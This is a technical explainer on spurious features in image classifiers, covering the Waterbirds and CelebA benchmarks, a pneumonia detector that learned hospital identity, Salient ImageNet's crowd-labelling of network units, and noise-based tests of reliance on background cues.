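# Spurious features in image classifiers: finding them, testing for them, and rebalancing data with generated images

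## What a spurious feature is and why classifiers use one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled pictures. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The labels give the class but don't indicate which part of the picture shows it. If most photographs of ducks in the training set show water, a network can get most of them right from the water, and it may then misclassify a duck on a lawn. Researchers call a cue like the water a spurious feature. Much of their work goes into finding such cues and measuring how far a classifier depends on them. Newer work generates extra training pictures in which the cue and the class do not always appear together.

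Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, define core features as the visual features that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that tend to appear with the object but are not part of it. For the class "band aid", for example, fingers are a spurious feature. *Spawrious* (2023), a later benchmark, adds the condition that the classifier must treat the cue as a feature of the class. Water that appears behind every duck but has no effect on a network's output would therefore not count. In this report, a spurious feature is one that often appears with the object, is not part of it, and affects the classifier's output. People use context too, and *Spawrious* calls a spurious feature "harmful" only if it triggers the class by itself, with the object absent.

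### From pixels to class scores

A network such as ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, passes a picture through a long series of layers. The layer just before the output holds 2,048 numbers. Each comes from one unit, which Singla and Feizi call a neural feature, and the number is high when the picture contains whatever pattern that unit responds to. This could be a beak or rippled water, or some mixture that nobody has a word for. For each class i the last layer then computes a weighted sum:

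score(i) = w(i,1)·r(1) + w(i,2)·r(2) + … + w(i,2048)·r(2048) + b(i)

Here r(j) is the value of unit j, w(i,j) is a learned weight and b(i) is a learned constant. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Unit j contributes w(i,j)·r(j) to the score of class i. The sum does not distinguish units that respond to the object from other units, so a water unit with a large weight can contribute more than a beak unit.

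Training sets the weights. In the standard procedure, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), it looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training pictures as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

The loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the network gives a lower probability to the correct label y of picture x. The formula uses only pictures and labels. A unit that responds to water lowers the loss on every picture of a swimming duck, so training raises its weight for "duck" for the same reason it raises the weight of a beak unit. Singla and Feizi point out that nobody has explicitly trained these networks to tell core regions from spurious ones, so their failure to do so is not very surprising.

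### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Most work on this problem uses an artificial data set called Waterbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class are on the matching background and 5% are on the other one.

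Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. A group, in this literature, is the set of images that share one class and one value of the spurious feature; *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, writes it as a pair of a label y and an attribute a. The 2019 paper gives only the total number of training images and the size of the smallest group. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists all four:

| Group | Training images | Test images | A rule that reads only the background |
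|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | all correct |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | all wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | all wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | all correct |

A rule that uses only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy when each group is scored separately, is 0%. The failure has little effect on average accuracy because the failing groups are so small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a network that got all of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points.

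Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way. It fitted the training images perfectly in all four groups. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group, so it had learned something about birds, but much less than you would conclude from the average.

The background rule would score only 50% on the raw test images, because the test set puts half of each class on each background. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the rule back up to 95%. *Change is Hard* (2023) reports 84.1% on average and 69.1% in the worst group for standard training on the same data, and the lower average probably comes from leaving out that weighting. Worst-group accuracy also varies with the training setup. In the 2019 paper alone, it fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and to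 6.7% when training stopped after a single pass through the data. A method that beats "standard training" by five points on Waterbirds may therefore have been compared with a weak version of standard training.

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious feature. The training set has 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women, and 1,387 blond men. Few of the men are blond, but three quarters of the women are not blond either, so gender alone is a poor guide to hair colour. However, a network that classified every woman correctly and labelled every man "not blond" would be right on 99.1% of the training images. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The test set contains 180 blond men, so each one changes that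 group's accuracy by more than half a point.

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) takes ordinary photographs from Visual Genome, whose annotators tagged the objects in each scene, and sorts them by tag into 12,868 sets such as "cat with sink". In one test, most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors. When Liang and Zou cut the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs from 12% to 1%, keeping the total at 1,700 training images, the worst-group accuracy of standard training fell from 71.5% to 56.2%. The software they used oversamples rare sets even in its "standard" setting, so these figures may overstate the accuracy of standard training. In another test, the training cats appeared with sofas and beds, and the test images were all dogs with shelves. Accuracy was 84.4% when the training dogs appeared with cabinets and beds, but 24.0% when they appeared with boats and surfboards,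 far below the 50% expected from guessing. Later benchmarks use a different split, which *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists as 2,276 training and 874 test images, so a MetaShift score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

### Why training settles on the wrong cue

Classifiers trained on Waterbirds can give more weight to the background than to the bird, even though the bird is the core feature and predicts the label every time, at least in principle, while the background predicts it 95% of the time. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) traces this to two properties of the training data: how large the majority groups are, and how clean the spurious signal is compared with the core signal.

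In their simulation, each of 3,000 examples consists of 100 "core" numbers and 100 "spurious" numbers. The core numbers scatter around +1 or −1 depending on the label, with a variance of 100. The spurious numbers scatter around +1 or −1 depending on a second attribute, with a variance of only 1. This attribute agrees with the label in 90% of examples. Averaging the 100 core numbers leaves a signal of size 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the best rule that uses only core numbers is wrong on about 16% of examples. Averaging the spurious numbers recovers the attribute almost perfectly, and a rule that uses the attribute to predict the label is wrong on only 10%, so the spurious numbers predict the label better than the core numbers do.

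A model large enough to fit every training example has to memorise those its rule gets wrong, which is about 480 examples for the core rule and 300 for the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training tends towards the solution with less to memorise, and their results are consistent with this. When they gave the rare groups extra weight so that all four groups counted equally, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%. The large models' worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, even though their average error was lower. Without the extra weight, no model of any size did well on the rare groups. When the four groups were the same size, the large models beat all the small ones on the worst group. The simulation uses logistic regression on random features, which is much simpler than a modern network. However, a small convolutional network on CelebA showed the same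 pattern. With the same reweighting, its worst-group error rose from 25.6% to over 60% as they widened it.

A network that relies on a spurious feature can still learn the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds and then tested them on the same kind of birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the usual backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. For a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The networks have units that respond to the bird, but the last layer gives too much weight to the units that respond to the background. Retraining only that layer, on a small set with groups of equal size, matched or beat the best methods of the time.

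These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that includes many birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test without pretraining. They used artificial pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half as the spurious cue and a harder image below. The core feature could usually still be recovered from the network's units, but not reliably when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the lower half showed a car or a truck.

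### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

The best-documented case outside the benchmarks is medical. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.

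A network was trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together and evaluated by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new images pooled from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the pooled test set was split by hospital, the AUC fell to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The higher pooled result makes sense if the network had learned to distinguish the hospitals and give higher scores to images from the one with more pneumonia. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was right on more than 99.9% of images from both hospitals.

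This evidence is circumstantial, but Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that provides stronger evidence. They built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. By design, the cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was nearly the same on pooled images (0.739) and in Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images and dropped to 0.641 in Indiana. Making the hospital a better predictor of pneumonia raised the detector's score on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but apparently made it work worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are rough because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise on pooled images is far too large to be noise.

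It is less clear which parts of the image identified the hospital. Heat maps from the network trained to name hospitals highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray. Nobody showed that the pneumonia network used the token in particular, although Kirichenko and colleagues, among others, describe pneumonia networks as relying on it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty, so painting out the token would not have removed the cue.

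### What "causal" means in this literature

Many papers call the object the "causal" part of an image and the rest "non-causal". *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) does so throughout. Salient ImageNet was first called Causal ImageNet, and its term "causal" later became "core". The change was a good one because "causal" can mean at least three different things.

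The word "spurious" mostly stands for a human judgement about what belongs to an object. In Waterbirds, the background is assumed to be irrelevant to the kind of bird. For Salient ImageNet, crowd workers decided whether a highlighted pattern was part of the main object. These are judgements about what a class name means, and they depend on the list of classes. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of the tench, a fish often shown in ImageNet in an angler's hands. The angler counts as spurious because the list has a class for the fish and none for the person. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that 12, or 4%, defined them in causal terms. Far more papers focused on whether a correlation holds up on new data (44%) or is relevant to the task (36%).

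An intervention on an image changes one thing, such as the background, while keeping the bird the same, and tests whether the classifier's answer changes. If it does, the new background caused the change, which is a causal finding about the classifier. The experiment cannot settle whether water is part of a duck, so a person must still judge that before anyone can call the result a fault.

A full causal model also specifies which variables in the world produce which others, including hidden ones. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) gives one for film reviews. The word "Titanic" predicts positive reviews because the data was collected with search engines, which tend to return good reviews of famous films. The word "not" predicts negative reviews because it changes what a sentence means. Only "Titanic" is clearly spurious. Checking such a model requires intervening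 in the world, which, as Bell and Wang point out, a fixed training set does not allow. This is probably why so few papers on image classifiers attempt one.

Zech and colleagues mention that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that detects the tube might do well at every hospital, so the correlation could hold up on new data. Editing the tube out of the image would show that the network uses it, but recognizing why this is a problem takes some knowledge of cause and effect in a hospital. Doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, so the network would miss the patients who still need one.

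### Robust models and diffusion models

In this field, a robust model is a network trained on pictures altered to fool it. For each training picture, the procedure searches for the small change in pixel values that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network to give the right label anyway. Such networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures, but the units in their last layers are easier for people to interpret. Heat maps of where a unit responds are clearer, and altering a picture to raise the unit's value tends to make something recognisable appear, whereas doing this with an ordinary network often produces only noise. Singla and Feizi rely on this to find out what the units respond to. "Robust" refers only to small changes in pixel values, so a robust model can still use the water to recognise a duck.

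A text-to-image diffusion model generates pictures from a written description. In training, one mixes a picture z₀ with random noise ε, in a proportion that depends on the step t:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The factor ᾱₜ shrinks as t grows, so late steps are almost pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from the noisy image, the step and the description. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, guided by the description. Stable Diffusion, a publicly available diffusion model, works on a compressed version of the image instead of the pixels. Diffusion models are attractive for work on spurious features because they can generate thousands of images of combinations that are rare in a dataset, such as the mismatched birds and backgrounds that appear in only 240 Waterbirds training images. Some generated images won't match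 their descriptions, so Yazdan Parast and colleagues put every one through two automatic checks before training on it.

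## How crowd workers label what a network's units respond to

The weights in a classifier's last layer show how much each unit adds to a class score, but they don't show whether the unit responds to the object, such as a duck, or to its background, such as water. A person has to look at pictures and decide. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 such units, which makes over two million class-unit pairs, so researchers must choose a few pairs to show people and decide what to ask about them. They usually recruit these people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do short tasks for small payments.

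### Asking about images and about errors

Some crowd methods don't involve the classifier. In the workflow from *Crowdsourcing Detection of Sampling Biases in Image Datasets* (2020), workers look for patterns in the data set. They might notice, for example, that every plane in a set of aeroplane pictures faces right. Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, describe the workflow's three steps. Workers first look at random samples of images and write a question and an answer about something the images have in common. They then answer the collected questions for other random samples. Finally, software turns the answers into statements about the data set, and workers judge whether each statement matches the real world. The workflow found biases both in data sets that the researchers had skewed on purpose and in widely used ones.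 It doesn't show whether any classifier uses these patterns, so they are only candidates for spurious features.

Mousavi and colleagues' own method checks only whether a data set contains at least a certain number of images, say 50, of a group named in advance. For example, a worker sees a set of images and says whether any of them shows a woman. If the answer is no, the algorithm rules out the whole set. Otherwise, it splits the set in half and asks again. In simulations, the number of questions never exceeded 6% of the number of images. However, the method cannot reveal a cue that nobody has thought of.

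Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, trained a network to detect eyeglasses in celebrity portraits with over 99% accuracy. They then showed crowd workers images that it had got wrong and asked why it had failed. The workers wrote 163 short reports, one of which blamed rimless, reflective glasses. For an image-captioning system, the researchers instead asked how the caption was wrong and collected 55 reports. Their software, Deblinder, extracts key phrases from the reports and places similar phrases close together on a map. Ten practitioners used it to form hypotheses about the eyeglass detector. Seven suspected thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected covered eyes.

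Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons not to trust such reports on their own. Workers see only failures, so many reports may mention clear frames even if the network does just as well on them as on dark ones. Workers may also mistake the cause, for instance if the people with clear frames also wore them low on the face. Deblinder therefore lets a developer find new images that fit a hypothesis, or edit an image (by darkening the frames, for instance) and run the network again. Cabrera and colleagues also retrained the detector with 673 extra images that matched the practitioners' main hypotheses. It did better at almost every training-set size than a detector retrained with 644 ordinary extra images, though the benefit of extra images shrank as the original training set grew.

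### Barlow and the cues it misses

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents Barlow, a method that also starts from errors but takes candidate cues from a network's units instead of workers' guesses. The researchers run every image through a robust ResNet-50 and record the values of its 2,048 units. For each class, they keep the 20 units whose values carry the most information about whether the classifier being tested got the image right. They then fit a small decision tree that splits the images by whether a unit's value is above or below a threshold, and a useful split puts many of the errors on one side.

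A standard ResNet-50, for example, misclassified 30.9% of the training images labelled "purse". Among purses for which unit 1456 had a value below 0.364, it misclassified 41.8%, and this group accounted for 64% of all purse errors. Images that strongly activate the unit suggest that it responds to buckles, which are a core feature because they are part of the purse, but one the network relies on too much. Another unit responds to dog collars, a spurious feature because a collar is not part of the dog. When the network predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% of the time when the collar unit had a low value.

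Singla and Feizi later pointed out that if a network gets nearly every image of a class right because of the background, this approach has few errors to explain, and the background unit carries little information about them. The collar was found only because the network also answered "Rhodesian ridgeback" for some dogs without a collar, and was often wrong about them. Even for a standard network with many errors, trees with a single split often found nothing. Singla and colleagues looked for groups of images that held over 20% of a class's errors and had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the class's average. They found one in 59.6% of classes when they grouped images by true label, and in 21.1% when they grouped them by the network's answer.

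### Choosing five units for each class

For Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi choose units without looking at errors. They use a robust ResNet-50 whose training guarded against pixel changes with a total (Euclidean) size of up to 3. For each class i, they take the training images that this network assigns to i and average the value of each unit j over them. They multiply the average, r̄(i,j), by the weight that connects the unit to the class:

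importance(i,j) = r̄(i,j) · w(i,j)

The importances of all 2,048 units add up to the average score for class i on these images, apart from the constant b(i). A unit with an average value of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8 has an importance of 0.4, so it ranks above a unit with an average value of 2 and a weight of 0.1, which has an importance of 0.2. Singla and Feizi keep the five units with the highest importance for each class.

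This choice can reveal a background that leads to correct answers, which Barlow would miss. But because the formula uses averages, a cue that appears in only a few images gets low importance even if it determines the answer in those images. The formula also considers one class at a time, so a water unit can rank high for several water birds without helping the network tell them apart.

### What the workers saw

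Workers saw three views of each unit. The top view showed the five images in which the unit had its highest values, chosen from those that the robust model assigns to the class. These images often have several things in common. If all five show ground, water and sky, a worker can't tell which one the unit responds to.

Heat maps appeared below these. A ResNet-50 has a small grid of numbers for each unit just before the final averaging step, which averages the grid to give the unit's value. Singla and Feizi rescale the grid to run from 0 to 1, stretch it to the size of the image, and call the result a neural activation map. Laid over the image in colour, the map is red where the unit responds most. They rescale each image's grid separately, so red shows where the unit responds but not how strongly.

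The last row came from a procedure called a feature attack. It starts from the original image and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's value, up to a limit on the total change. Because the network is robust, this makes the pattern that the unit responds to more prominent. In one case the heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack amplified the wires.

The evidence that people can read these pictures comes mainly from the Barlow paper. Singla and colleagues had 312 workers describe 1,200 such visualisations. More than 800 of these had average ratings above 3 out of 5 both for how easy the unit was to understand and for how confident the workers were. Workers named the heat maps as the most useful part in 43% of answers, the feature attack in 18%, and both together in 32%. In the Salient ImageNet study, Singla and Feizi told workers to ignore the feature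 attacks, which were labelled "amplified", unless the red region covered several objects. Those workers seem to have relied on the heat maps even more. Their written reasons contain "highlighted", the label on the heat maps, over 1,200 times and "amplified" 29 times. Because of the instruction, these counts are poor evidence that feature attacks are unhelpful.

### The question and the vote

Next to the unit, workers saw a description of the class: its names, a broad category such as "invertebrates", a definition, links to Wikipedia and three example photographs. The task then asked: "Which of the following best describes the focus of the red region" in the heat maps? There were three possible answers:

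- the background of the main object, such as greenery behind a grasshopper
- some other object that is not part of the main object, such as a baby in a bassinet or the branch a bird sits on
- some part of the main object, such as a cat's whiskers

Workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and had to give a reason.

Singla and Feizi chose this wording after an earlier one failed. They had first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible legs is still recognisably a dog. Asking whether the region is part of the object fixed this, but the votes no longer show whether someone needs to see the region to recognise the object.

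Five workers judged each unit. A unit counts as spurious if at least three of them choose either the background or another object, so two votes for "background", one for "other object" and two for "main object" would make it spurious by 3–2. For unit 625, one of the top five for the class "barn spider", all five workers said that the red region was on part of the main object, so the unit counts as core for that class. Four of them gave the spider's legs as the reason, and the other wrote only that the focus was on the spider. Unit 957 also got five votes for the main object, for the class "ruffed grouse", although some workers wrote that it responded to the bird's feathers and another wrote that it responded to the wing.

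Taking the majority of five workers' answers removes only some of the mistakes. If each worker were wrong one time in five, independently of the others, the majority would still be wrong about 6% of the time. Most units are core, and nearly 60 of every 1,000 core units would be mislabeled as spurious. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because a confusing heat map can mislead several workers at once. Singla and Feizi accepted only workers with at least 1,000 earlier tasks and an approval rate of 95%, and they rejected short or generic reasons. They paid 10 cents per answer, or about $8 an hour, which allows 45 seconds per answer. The 5,800 answers cost about $580, before any fees. The 205 workers gave about 28 answers each (the paper's figure of 5.66 tasks per worker seems to count each unit once instead of five times).

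### From 232 classes to 1,000

In the first study, Singla and Feizi covered 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, choosing those on which a standard or a robust ResNet-50 did especially well or badly. Workers voted 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious unit. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. A practitioner in the Barlow study had come across the same problem with seat belts and complained that one unit looked like a hair detector.

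Some units are spurious for several classes. One that responds to tree branches is spurious for both the titi (a monkey) and the junco (a bird), and the network can confuse the two. Unit 925 is spurious for the black swan, the red-breasted merganser (a duck) and the hippopotamus, presumably because it responds to water. It is the most important of all 2,048 units for the merganser and the hippopotamus.

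A vote based on five images is only useful for testing classifiers if it holds for many more. For each pair, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class with the highest values for the unit, about 5% of the class, and used the neural activation maps as masks. In a second study, they showed workers the five highest and five lowest of these 65 images. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs, a majority said that the heat maps focused on the same thing in both sets. Workers didn't see the 55 images in between, but the maps for those probably focus on the same thing too if both ends of the range match.

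In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) repeated the vote for the other 768 classes and called the enlarged data set, which has more than a million masks, Salient ImageNet-1M. They also made the check harder by using the top 260 images for each pair, or 20% of the class. Workers saw the five of these with the lowest values and ten that the researchers drew at random from the rest. They had to say whether any heat map looked out of place, and then whether all the groups of images focused on the same thing.

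| | Salient ImageNet | Salient ImageNet-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Class-unit pairs | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 (13.8%) | 630 (12.6%) |
| Classes with a spurious unit | 93 (40.1%) | 357 (35.7%) |
| Classes with five spurious units | 3 | 15 |
| Images per pair in the check | 65 | 260 |
| Spurious pairs confirmed | 152 of 160 (95%) | 547 of 630 (86.83%) |
| Core pairs confirmed | not tested | 4,216 of 4,370 (96.48%) |

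Among the 768 added classes, 468 of 3,840 pairs were spurious, or 12.2%, so the extreme classes in the first study were not very different from the rest. (The new total implies 162 spurious pairs in the original classes, two more than the first paper reports.)

The masks for spurious features are less reliable than those for core features. Workers failed to confirm 13% of the spurious pairs and 3.5% of the core pairs. One likely reason is that nearly every picture of a class shows the object, while a particular background may appear in fewer than 260 of them, so the unit would respond to something else further down the list. In tests that use the masks, a mask labelled "water" may therefore cover a different part of the scene in some images.

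### One unit, two labels

Workers label each pair of a class and a unit, because the same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. One unit in the robust model appears to respond to mountains. According to the votes that Singla and colleagues collected, it is core for "volcano", "valley" and a class of mountains, and spurious for "Alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski". Deleting the unit would therefore remove a spurious feature from three classes and a core feature from three others. A repair has to adjust individual weights, for instance by lowering the one that connects the mountain unit to "Alpine ibex" and leaving the one for "volcano" unchanged.

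A cue that workers label "spurious" can still be useful. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick whose flame is so bright that it hides the stick. The flame is good evidence of a matchstick even though it isn't part of one.

### What five units and a heat map leave out

The figure of 357 classes is probably an underestimate, because Singla and Feizi looked at only five of the 2,048 units for each class. In the first study, workers found at least 19 spurious units at each rank from one to five, and more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. Nothing suggests that the number drops sharply at rank six, and Singla and Feizi say that a thorough analysis may need more than five units per class.

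The method also assumes that each unit responds to one thing. In the Barlow study, Singla and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft to each describe the units behind two sets of errors. Ten described both, but four failed on one, in some cases because the unit seemed to respond to two or more things, such as sky and wires. Voting doesn't work for a unit that responds to both a bird and its branch, because either answer would be partly wrong. A later method, neural PCA, analyzes combinations of units instead.

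Finally, workers judge where a red region lies, so the cue must have a location in the image. Singla and Feizi say that heat maps and feature attacks may not show cues such as gender and race. In the CelebA hair-colour task, for example, a heat map that covers a man's face doesn't show whether the unit responds to his gender, his beard or his expression.

### Can explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

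Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) raise a more general doubt in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background planted in one class as a cue. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and every class.

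They then tried three kinds of explanation on both types of network: heat maps of the pixels that affect a class score, tests of how much the network depends on a concept the user specifies, and lists of the training images that most influenced an answer. When a network used the tag, its heat maps highlighted the tag in images that contained it, but showed no recognisable sign of a problem in images that didn't. The heat maps of normal networks often highlighted the tag too, which caused false alarms. The blurred background was hard to detect with heat maps or concept tests, even for someone who knew about it.

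Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When the classifier relied on a planted cue, participants who had not been warned about possible cues gave a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made them a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, only those given the concept test had a median rating of 2, while those given heat maps or training images had a median of 3.

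Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple synthetic images. They then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which type of network had produced it. With heat maps from unseen networks, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue, where guessing would give 50%. For images of the affected class that lacked the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time. So the heat maps contain information about an unknown cue, but often in a form that people can't see. This would be hard to use in practice, because the classifier learned from 70 networks with the fault and 70 without it, and a developer who could build those would already know the cue.

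Salient ImageNet avoids the main difficulty that Adebayo and colleagues describe, which is that their participants had to notice a problem without knowing which images would show it. Its workers see the five images that activate a unit most. If a network had a unit for hospital tags with a large weight for one class, those images would show the tag, and nobody would need to suspect tags beforehand. The question is also much easier, since workers only have to say whether a red patch is on the object, not whether a network is fit for use. Even the blurred background might get enough votes for "background", although workers would probably not realise that the blur was the cue.

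This answer is weaker because the robust model is not the network people want to inspect. Singla and colleagues warn that the robust model's units describe attributes of the data, and that the inspected network may not represent the same attributes. A vote of "spurious" is therefore evidence about one robust ResNet-50 and could be a false alarm for any other classifier. Singla and Feizi check for this by adding noise to the masked regions. Missed cues are harder to rule out. Robust training discourages a network from using anything that a small change in pixel values could erase, so a robust model may ignore a faint watermark that an ordinary network relies on. Adebayo and colleagues tested ordinary networks. To test the robust-model approach directly, one could plant the same tags, stripes and blur, train a robust model on those images, and count how often workers vote the planted cue spurious.

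## Measuring reliance by adding noise to parts of an image

To check whether a classifier uses a cue that workers voted spurious, Singla and Feizi add random noise to the part of the image that shows it and measure how far accuracy falls. If the classifier ignores that part, the noise should make no difference. The formula is:

noisy image = x + σ · (z ⊙ m)

Here x is the image, and m is the mask, which in Salient ImageNet is a unit's heat map. The term z is noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask runs from 0 to 1, so a pixel with a mask value of 0.5 gets half as much noise as one with a value of 1. The number σ sets the overall strength of the noise. Singla and Feizi use 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, which still lets people see what the picture shows.

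Painting the region black would be simpler, but these classifiers were not trained on images with black patches, so their accuracy might fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the cue is gone. Adding noise leaves the region's content in place, which also helps when a mask is inaccurate. Noisy images are still unfamiliar, though, and some networks tolerate noise much better than others.

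The clearest example is the drake, a male duck. For each unit, the test uses the 65 images that have a mask for it. Without noise, a standard ResNet-50 classifies 95.4% of drakes correctly. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowers this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, or 27 images. The drop is at most 4.6 points, or three images, when the noise is on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head.

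Singla and Feizi found a similar pattern in 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, where noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This is a weaker condition than the one the drake class meets, because it compares only the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core region. Noise on a larger region also changes the image more, but the trends were similar when Singla and Feizi made the total change about equal.

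Networks can differ greatly in how much they rely on the same cue. In later tests, Singla and colleagues added noise to a spurious background region in 65 pictures of three-toed sloths. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 32.3% for a ResNet-50, but only from 87.7% to 83.1% for a vision transformer. (A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and combines information from all of them in each layer, whereas a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 builds up from small neighbourhoods.) For CLIP, a network that learned from images and their captions, accuracy fell from 67.7% to zero. The workers had voted this cue spurious, but the ordinary vision transformer hardly relied on it.

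### Two accuracies that could not be compared

Singla and Feizi also used two numbers to describe a whole classifier. Core accuracy is its accuracy with noise on the spurious regions, which leaves the core features intact. Spurious accuracy is its accuracy with noise on the core regions. A classifier that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. In the four standard networks they tested, both accuracies fell by similar amounts at every noise level. They concluded that the networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region.

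That conclusion is doubtful, because the two numbers came from different images. Core accuracy was measured only on images with a spurious mask, and spurious accuracy only on images with a core mask. In the enlarged data set, 357 classes have a spurious unit and 985 have a core unit, so the numbers could differ because some classes are easier. The masks also overlapped. Singla and colleagues show a "background" mask that covers much of the object, and noise there would damage the core features too, making the two drops in accuracy look more alike than they should.

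Their revised version uses the same images for both numbers, about 226,000 from the 985 classes with a core unit. For each image, they merge the core masks by taking the highest value at each pixel. The merged mask often misses part of the object, so they enlarge it by giving each pixel the highest value in the 5-by-5 square around it, and do this 15 times. Each round adds two pixels, so the mask grows by 30 pixels on every side of an image that is 224 pixels wide. With c̃ as the enlarged mask, the two accuracies become:

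core accuracy: accuracy on x + σ · (z ⊙ (1 − c̃))

spurious accuracy: accuracy on x + σ · (z ⊙ c̃)

The spurious masks are no longer used, so core accuracy now covers everything outside the enlarged mask, including cues that no worker saw. But cues close to the object mostly count as core. For example, the fingers that hold a band aid probably fall within the 30-pixel margin.

### Relative core sensitivity

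A network that tolerates noise anywhere will have two high accuracies and a small gap between them, whether or not it uses the background. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the largest gap that a network with the same average accuracy could have. They took the idea from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022), which calls the same formula relative foreground sensitivity.

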